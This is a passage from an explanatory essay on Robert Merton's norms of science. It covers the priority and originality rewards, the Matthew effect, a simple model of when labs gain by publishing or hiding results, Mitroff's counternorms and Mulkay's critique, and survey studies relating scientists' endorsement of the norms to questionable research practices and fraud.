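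Merton's best example is Darwin, who had worked on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing the same theory in 1858. Darwin was upset at losing his claim to originality and ashamed of being upset. He wrote that he would rather burn his whole book than have Wallace or anyone else think he had behaved in a paltry spirit. He left the matter to two friends, who presented both men's work at the same meeting.

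Merton also argues that too much emphasis on originality leads to misconduct. He had made a similar argument about American society in "Social Structure and Anomie" (1938). When a culture urges everyone toward a goal that many people cannot reach by legitimate means, some of them cheat and others give up. Most scientists never make a major discovery, however hard they work. In a later summary, Merton writes that the emphasis on originality can become "pathogenic" and lists its occasional side effects: cooking evidence, hoarding one's own data while freely using other people's, and failing to acknowledge predecessors.

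In 1942 Merton credited scrutiny by peers with keeping cheating down. In 1957 he still thought fraud was rare, but he traced the temptation to the same rewards that motivate scientists to publish. This complicates his earlier account, because better checking makes cheating riskier but doesn't reduce those rewards.

Merton returned to the conflict between originality and humility in "The Ambivalence of Scientists" (1963). In "The Matthew Effect in Science" (1968), he asked whether rewards in science are distributed fairly, drawing on Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates reported that famous scientists receive too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. It is a problem for universalism because a scientist's reputation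 is supposed to be irrelevant when others judge new work.

One case Merton cites shows how hard the effect is to isolate. In 1966 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two joint papers back to back, each man listed first on one. The paper listing Lewontin first collected about 525 citations and the other about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame among population geneticists. But his paper reported results about natural populations while Hubby's described the method, so population geneticists may have had more use for the results.

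The 1968 paper may itself be a better example. Merton published it under his name alone, but admitted in 1973 that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been a co-author. The University of Pennsylvania's list now includes her name.

### Does it pay to share?

Merton's theory suggests that duty and self-interest both give scientists reason to publish. He wrote in 1942 that "the incentive of recognition" adds to the pressure on them to do so. But publishing a result also helps rivals reach the next one. An illustration with invented numbers shows when that matters.

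Suppose two equally fast labs, A and B, are racing through a project with two equally difficult steps. The first lab to publish step one earns credit c1, and the first to publish step two earns c2. Neither lab can begin step two without the result of step one. At any moment, the two labs are equally likely to finish their current step next, no matter how long they have spent on it. Lab A finishes step one first.

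If A publishes at once, it gets credit c1 and both labs start step two together. A then has an even chance of finishing step two first, so its expected credit is c1 + c2/2.

Now suppose A hides its result, while B publishes whatever it finds. Half the time, A completes step two before B completes step one, publishes everything and collects c1 + c2. The other half of the time, B completes step one first, publishes it and takes c1. Both labs then work on step two, and A wins c2 in half of these cases. A's expected credit from hiding is (c1 + c2)/2 + c2/4, which equals c1/2 + 3c2/4.

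A can therefore expect more credit from publishing its result than from hiding it only if c1, the credit for step one, is more than half of c2, the credit for step two. If each step earns 1, A can expect 1.5 from publishing and 1.25 from hiding. If step one earns 0.2 and step two earns 1.8, A can expect 1.1 from publishing and 1.45 from hiding. The total credit is 2 in both cases, but in the second a lab that cares only about credit will keep its result secret.

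In this example, a secretive rival doesn't make A more secretive, because A can no longer tell whether it is ahead. If A finishes step one and has heard nothing from B, the probability is 2/3 that A is ahead and 1/3 that B already has the same result. Publishing instead of hiding changes A's expected credit by (c1 − c2)/4 if A is ahead and by c1/2 if B has the same result. The weighted average is (2c1 − c2)/6, which is positive exactly when c1 is more than half of c2, as before.

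The philosopher Remco Heesen studies a more general model in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017). Heesen was answering Michael Strevens's argument that scientists would be wise to agree to share, but that an individual who wants credit does better by breaking the agreement. Heesen proves that sharing can be rational for such an individual even if nobody enforces the rule, and concludes that the rewards for priority are in many cases enough to explain how the norm arose and why it lasts.

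The illustration is consistent with Heesen's claim when the two steps earn similar credit, but the lopsided case shows why the claim holds "in many cases" rather than always. If a field gives nearly all the credit to whoever completes the last step, its members have a reason to hide the earlier ones, and only the norm or some sanction will make them share. Giving more credit for intermediate results, such as data sets, would reduce the conflict. The example leaves out the work of writing up a result, which discourages early publication, and the harm that a reputation for secrecy can do to a lab, which encourages it.

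### Where CUDOS comes from

Merton's essay lists universalism before communism, so the initials of his norms spell CUDOS only if the first two are swapped. Somebody swapped them, presumably because the result sounds like "kudos", from the Greek for glory. It is unclear who did this or when the acronym first appeared in print. Aberdein's *Real Science*, a 2003 review of the physicist John Ziman's book of the same name, credits Merton with both the acronym and a list of five norms, but the 1942 essay has four norms and no acronym. The pun fits Merton's later theory better than it fits the essay, because he came to think that scientists were rewarded with glory from their peers.

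The extra norm, originality, comes from a second reading of the letters in CUDOS. The O and S can together stand for organized skepticism, or the O can stand for originality and the S for skepticism alone. Turner traces the second reading to Ziman's suggestion that originality should count as a norm, and observes that many recent explanations of the acronym follow it.

It is reasonable to give originality a letter in CUDOS, because Merton treated it as a demand on scientists in 1957. But using the O for originality drops the word "organized", and with it the idea that doubt is a shared duty. Humility, which Merton had paired with originality, never got a letter. Turner adds that people sometimes call replication the fifth norm. Including it would make a very different list, since a scientist who repeats an experiment is not trying to be first.

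### PLACE and DECAY

Ziman used the five-norm version to describe university science as it used to be, and coined a contrasting acronym, PLACE, for industrial research. In industry, the results are proprietary, so the employer may keep them. Researchers work on local technical problems, which may add nothing to general understanding. The organization is authoritarian, and managers decide what to do. The work is commissioned to solve specific problems, and employers value the researcher as an expert, not for originality.

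According to Aberdein, Ziman thought that PLACE had come to drive university research as much as CUDOS did. Ziman called the mixture "post-academic science", a name he also used in the title of an earlier article (Ziman 1996). He believed the change was permanent, although scientists hoped the new pressures were temporary and kept describing their work in the old terms. He was undecided whether the change was for the worse.

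The two lists conflict only in part. Proprietary research plainly conflicts with communism, but local research is compatible with universalism. A chemist hired to stop corrosion in one factory's pipes still has to test the remedy by impersonal criteria. "Local" describes the choice of problem, which Merton separated from the standards for judging an answer. PLACE also differs from the counternorms that other critics proposed, because it began as a description of industry. Aberdein remarks that Ziman relied on his own long experience as a scientist and administrator and offered no case studies, which makes it hard to know how far the mixture has gone.

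Some universities have also started paying scientists for each publication. *The Reward System of Science* describes a study of Chinese institutions that had done this since the late 1990s, in amounts that could exceed a professor's annual salary. In Merton's account, scientists receive recognition first and money later. A bonus for each paper reverses the order, because the scientist gets the money before colleagues have decided whether the paper is useful to them.

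Macfarlane (2024), in *The DECAY of Merton's scientific norms and the new academic ethos*, argues that the damage to Merton's norms now comes largely from within universities, whereas Merton saw the threat as coming from outside, mainly from nationalism and racism. Macfarlane blames neoliberalism and global markets, which he thinks have given universities a rival set of norms: differentialism, egoism, capitalism and advocacy. These supply the first four letters of DECAY. He adds that the humanities and social sciences have come to resemble the natural sciences. Academics respond by adapting in practice to what their universities demand, while remaining largely committed to Merton's norms in theory.

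The contrast with Merton is fair to the essays of 1938 and 1942 but not to his later work. In 1957 he identified science's own rewards for originality as a cause of misconduct. In 1988 he warned that renewed secrecy, partly from "entrepreneurial science", would bring major changes to how science works if it lasted. It is also debatable whether market pressure comes from within, since governments and companies exert much of it and university managers pass it on. Macfarlane's argument is conceptual, but surveys can test his claim that academics believe in one set of norms and live by another.

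## Do scientists accept the norms and act on them?

Macfarlane claims that academics believe in one set of norms and live by another. That claim concerns what scientists endorse and what they do, but Merton's theory also requires the norms to explain something about how science works. A biologist may sincerely believe that everyone should share data and still withhold her own. Another may share all her data only because a journal requires it. The second biologist's conduct fits the norm of communism, but her belief in the norm doesn't explain it, although the journal editors' belief might.

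### The moon scientists

A well-known challenge to Merton's norms came from Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, who interviewed scientists studying the rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back from the moon. His article *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) describes a study of 42 prominent scientists over three and a half years. Mitroff writes in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he interviewed each of them four times, generally between missions, from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. The American Institute of Physics' archive guide, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), counts 271 interviews. Four interviews with each of 42 people would total only 168, so the guide's count presumably includes other sessions or other people.

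The timing was useful because many of these scientists had theories about the moon's origin before anyone had a sample to test them on. Mitroff asked which colleagues would be least likely to change their minds when the data arrived, and the same three names kept coming up. The participants rated these three and two other scientists on ten scales. They saw the three as biased, rigid and aggressive, but also as brilliant and extremely creative. Over the three years, they noticed virtually no change in these men's positions on the hypotheses associated with them. These are colleagues' impressions, so they don't show whether the evidence should have changed anyone's mind.

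Nearly all the participants laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist, and many said that scientists *should* be committed to their theories. One argued that each side of a dispute needs an advocate or its case will never be heard. Others said that studying the moon takes more energy than a neutral person would have, and that nobody listens to neutral statements. They still considered cheating unacceptable. One said that a good scientist looks for data to defend a theory but changes the theory if most of the evidence contradicts it.

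Mitroff concluded that science also has counternorms, which oppose Merton's norms but which scientists may also treat as legitimate. Particularism, which lets scientists consider who is making a claim, opposes universalism. Secrecy opposes communism, interestedness opposes disinterestedness, and organized dogmatism opposes organized skepticism. Mitroff argued that science needs the conflict between the two sets. In a passage that Davis (2007) quoted on a library-licensing mailing list, he wrote that every norm is restrained and that science would probably collapse if any were not. Secrecy, for example, can give a team time to check a result without losing priority.

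That is a good reason to wait a few months, but not to withhold a result permanently. By Merton's own test, a useful practice is a norm only if people also disapprove when someone fails to follow it. Commitment to a theory partly meets this test, since one participant said that a disinterested scientist, if one existed, "probably wouldn't be worth much as a scientist." Secrecy would meet it if scientists blamed a colleague for publishing too freely.

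The interviews are stronger evidence against the picture of the scientist as a neutral observer than against Merton. The participants used "disinterested" to mean having no personal stake, whereas Merton's norm concerns the control of distorted claims, whatever the motives. Their defense of bias depends on rivals attacking weak claims, which is close to Merton's idea of policing by peers. Lunar science was also an unusual field because, as one participant pointed out, theorists dominated it, since until recently nobody had been able to do experimental work on the moon. Mitroff granted that many of the arguments for commitment might be rationalizations.

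### Norms as excuses

The British sociologist Michael Mulkay made a more radical objection in *Norms and ideology in science* (1976). He argued that what sociologists had called the normative structure of science is better understood as an ideology. In his view, scientists use the norms and counternorms as a vocabulary to justify themselves and criticize others. They also use it outside science to support their claims to public money and independence.

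Suppose some astronomers detect a strange signal and wait three months before publishing. Rivals accuse them of secrecy, and they reply that they had to make sure the signal was real. If they had published within a week, the rivals could have accused them of haste, and they could have replied that findings belong to everyone. Since the astronomers can cite a respectable principle for either choice, we can't use the principles to predict which choice they will make.

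This is a serious problem for anyone who cites a norm to explain a particular decision. But an excuse works only if other scientists accept it, and they do not accept every excuse. If the astronomers had delayed so that a rival would waste a year's grant, they would have had to hide that motive. A vocabulary of justification can therefore discourage conduct that nobody could defend in public, even if it leaves scientists plenty of freedom elsewhere. It is also hard to see why accusations of secrecy would hurt if nobody believed in openness, as Merton's argument from condemned breaches suggests.

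Zuckerman gave the standard reply to people who point out that scientists break the norms. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) quotes her as writing that norms "are, of course, not behavior" but standards that people take into account and use to judge behavior. This answers the complaint that scientists are often secretive or biased, but it does not fully answer Mulkay's argument that the standards may be too flexible to guide anyone.

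Merton had written about conflicting obligations before Mitroff did. In "The Ambivalence of Scientists" he wrote that scientists should make new knowledge available quickly but should not rush into print. Mitroff says his article supports the idea, which Merton developed with the sociologist Elinor Barber, that institutions contain potentially conflicting norms. After James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure shocked readers with its account of a race, Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, called it a myth that only modern scientists tried to beat one another to discoveries.

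Merton and Mitroff agreed that scientists face conflicting demands. They differed over how much weight the opposing standards carry, a question that a survey can investigate.

### What American scientists said about themselves and others

For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries surveyed 3,247 early-career and mid-career researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey's statements covered Merton's four norms, two later additions (self-government by scientists and judging work by quality rather than quantity), and a counternorm for each of the six. Respondents rated how far each statement should describe scientists, how far it described their own conduct, and how far it described the typical conduct of others. They gave 0 for very little or not at all, 1 for some extent and 2 for a great extent.

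The researchers then compared each person's total for the norms with their total for the counternorms, and counted totals within one point of each other as a tie. Christensen, Freese and Miguel (2019), in *What Is Ethical Research?*, report that roughly 90% of respondents favored the norms as ideals. About 60–70% said their own conduct followed the norms more than the counternorms. About 5–10% said this of other scientists, while 60–75% thought other scientists mostly followed the counternorms.

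These scientists did not give the two sets of norms equal weight as ideals. That favors Merton over Mitroff, though scientists may be less willing to endorse secrecy in general than to support keeping a particular result secret.

The two accounts of scientists' conduct are hard to reconcile, because if about two-thirds of scientists mostly follow the norms, the typical scientist does too. Christensen and colleagues are inclined to trust the less favorable answers, those about other scientists. They compare the survey with research on corruption, in which economists ask business owners about bribes paid by firms like theirs, because few people will admit to paying bribes themselves.

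The comparison has some force, but scientists' views of their colleagues are also biased. Suppose five people in a field of a hundred hoard their data. The others may all have heard about those five and think of them when a survey asks about typical conduct. A scientist may also be describing rivals, whereas the business owner is in effect describing people in the same position. The truth probably lies between the two sets of answers, but we can't tell where from the survey.

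The team's 2010 paper, "Extending the Mertonian Norms", again found much lower support for counternorms than for norms, according to Bray and von Storch. Differences between disciplines showed no clear pattern, except that physicists, mathematicians and engineers were at an extreme. Among early-career researchers, for example, they gave less support to particularism and self-interest. This paper also drew on scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, so it provides little evidence about fields far from medicine.

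A smaller study found a similar gap. According to an abstract quoted by PSU Psychology (2023), Kardash and Edwards (2012) asked 63 science interns and their faculty mentors about Merton's norms and Mitroff's counternorms. The mentors endorsed the norms more strongly than the interns did, but believed that scientists' behavior reflected the counternorms more.

Some of the disagreement may come from different views about when to share. Bray and von Storch surveyed 286 climate scientists in 2013, with a response rate of about 7%. Most supported sharing materials with peers and giving others access to their data after the first publication. They were much more divided about whether a scientist may keep initial findings secret to secure full credit. A researcher who shares her data only after publication could consider herself open, while a rival waiting for the data considers her secretive.

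### The newer surveys

Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analyzed a much larger 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. They describe a "small majority" as committed to communism, universalism and organized skepticism. Support for disinterestedness was weaker. A small majority thought researchers should at least sometimes change their interests to get funding. In the results section, Brooker and Allum report that a sizable majority would allow personal beliefs and values to influence intellectual work at least sometimes, but in the discussion they call those who think beliefs and values should influence it a substantial minority. The difference may depend on whether "sometimes" counts as agreement.

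The survey also asked how often respondents had engaged in eight questionable research practices over the previous three years. These practices, such as leaving out results that contradict one's hypothesis or adding authors who contributed too little, weaken research but fall short of fraud. Researchers who scored one standard deviation higher on commitment to the norms scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on these practices, after adjustment for career stage, field, sex and type of contract. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.

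The association is small. When Brooker and Allum added the norms to their statistical model, the unexplained variation between individuals fell from 0.84 to 0.82. Differences between employers and between countries also accounted for only about 1% and 1.7% of the variation, before the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The 2021 survey combined the norms into a single score. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) separated them, using 3,050 responses collected in late 2024. He asked how often researchers *should* behave in various ways, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 4.72 for organized skepticism, 4.08 for universalism and 3.98 for communism. This table shows how each score was related to questionable practices, with the other factors in the model held constant.

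| Factor | Change in questionable practices, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Universalism | -0.14 | -0.18 to -0.10 |
| Communism | -0.04 | -0.08 to 0.00 |
| Organized skepticism | -0.15 | -0.20 to -0.10 |
| Pressure to publish | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |

Two of the norms were about as strongly related to questionable practices as publication pressure was, but in the opposite direction. All these effects are small. The standard deviation for questionable practices was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, so the coefficient for universalism amounts to a difference of about 0.05 points.

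Brooker also found that pressure to publish was less strongly linked to questionable practices among people who supported universalism more. The coefficient for pressure was 0.12 at average support and about 0.08 one standard deviation above it. This could easily be chance, because the result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance and was one of ten such interactions in an exploratory part of the analysis.

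Small coefficients do not prove that the norms have little effect on science, because surveys like these compare scientists with one another and can detect a norm's influence only where people differ in their support for it. If nearly all drivers in a country agree that they should keep to the same side of the road, differences in how strongly they agree would predict very few accidents, yet the rule would still explain why most cars don't collide. Organized skepticism, which averaged 4.72 out of 5, may be somewhat similar. Merton's claim is about a standard that scientists share, so testing it would require comparing communities that have it with communities that lack it.

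### Do the questions measure Merton's norms?

The 2021 survey had only five statements about the norms, and some fit Merton's definitions poorly.

| Norm | Merton's meaning | What the 2021 survey asked |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Judge claims by impersonal criteria and open careers to anyone competent | Should researchers always publish scientifically sound findings? |
| Communism | Treat findings as common property and publish them | Should researchers openly share new findings with colleagues? |
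| Disinterestedness | Scrutiny by peers makes it costly to distort claims for private interests | Should personal beliefs and values influence intellectual work? Should researchers change their interests to get funding? |
| Organized skepticism | Suspend judgment and examine every belief by evidence and logic | Should researchers consider all new evidence? |

The universalism question is closer to the duty to publish, which Merton placed under communism. Someone could agree that all sound findings should be published and still dismiss papers by foreigners or women. *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*, a survey of the German public, uses a definition of universalism closer to Merton's, that research results should be independent of researchers' personal characteristics. The 2007 survey's statement about judging research only on its merit is also closer to his definition.

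The question about funding has a different problem. A zoologist who switches from studying frogs to mosquitoes because malaria research has more money may still report every result honestly. Merton did not object to outside interests affecting what scientists studied, provided they did not distort the findings. The question about beliefs and values is similarly ambiguous, because values may influence what someone studies or what she concludes. Weak support for these statements therefore does not show that scientists tolerate biased claims.

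The 2007 survey defined disinterestedness as being motivated by the desire for knowledge and not by personal gain, which is the reading Merton rejected. The matching counternorm described scientists as competing for funding and recognition, although Merton's theory of rewards predicts that they will compete for recognition.

Brooker wrote five statements for each norm, but the disinterestedness statements did not form a distinct group when he checked which answers went together. He did not make disinterestedness a separate scale, and he reports no coefficient for it. After he removed other weak items, ten of the original twenty statements remained. He suggests that the norms may be poorly measured or less coherent in practice than in theory. Another possible reason is that Merton was describing an arrangement between scientists, and asking individuals about their ideals may be the wrong way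 to measure it. A more direct measure would record how often colleagues check results and what happens to people who distort them.

The remaining scales were not very consistent either. Researchers often measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the statements in a scale correlate more strongly, and many treat 0.7 as a rough minimum. Brooker's scales scored 0.59 for universalism, 0.52 for communism and 0.48 for organized skepticism. Low consistency usually makes associations look weaker than they are, so it may have reduced the coefficient for communism. But it can't easily explain why that coefficient is so much smaller than the one for organized skepticism, whose scale was the least consistent of the three.

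The ideals also overlap somewhat with the conduct they are supposed to predict. Respondents to the 2021 survey said whether researchers should always publish sound findings, and then whether they themselves had withheld findings that contradicted their theories. A link between the answers shows that people who believe in publishing are less likely to report holding back results. That is relevant to whether scientists act on their ideals, but it is weaker evidence that a general scientific ethos protects research.

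All of these surveys rely on what scientists say about themselves. People who are candid about cutting corners may also be candid about not caring much for the norms, which would create a link between the two answers even if the norms had no effect on conduct. Brooker did not measure respondents' wish to look good or independently check their behavior. Even if the answers are accurate, it is uncertain whether scientists cut corners because they care little for a norm or stop caring about it after they have cut corners.

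Brooker invited 18,376 people who had completed the 2021 survey and volunteered for further research, and about 19% took part. These volunteers may be unusually interested in research integrity. Because the participants came from the earlier survey, the 2026 results are not a fully independent confirmation of the 2024 results.

### Questionable practices and fraud

Brooker reports that most surveys and meta-analyses put the share of researchers who engage in questionable practices between 12.5% and 34%. The estimates depend heavily on which practices a survey lists, how often someone must have engaged in them to be counted, and over what period. In Brooker's own data, about 29% said they had often or always engaged in at least one practice during the previous three years. His list includes practices much less serious than inventing data, such as citing papers without reading them.

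Merton claimed a "virtual absence" of fraud in science. Martinson's 2005 survey of American scientists found that 33% admitted breaking rules of research conduct in the previous three years. This does not directly refute Merton, because his claim was about fraud, and the journalist Maura Lerner reported that falsification was uncommon. Daniele Fanelli's 2009 review of surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. That is hardly a "virtual absence", and some scientists who had committed fraud presumably did not admit it.

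Questionable practices are a greater problem for Merton's view that peer scrutiny keeps fraud rare, because peers can examine only what researchers report. Suppose a psychologist tests twenty unrelated effects, none of which is real, and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she gets one and publishes only that result, every number in the paper may be correct, and readers will have no sign that the other nineteen tests found nothing.

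The error may then go uncorrected until another laboratory repeats the test. Fraud can also escape notice. Christensen and colleagues cite Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who repeatedly committed fraud. Because nobody was monitoring him, he compared the temptation to having a cookie jar on his desk.
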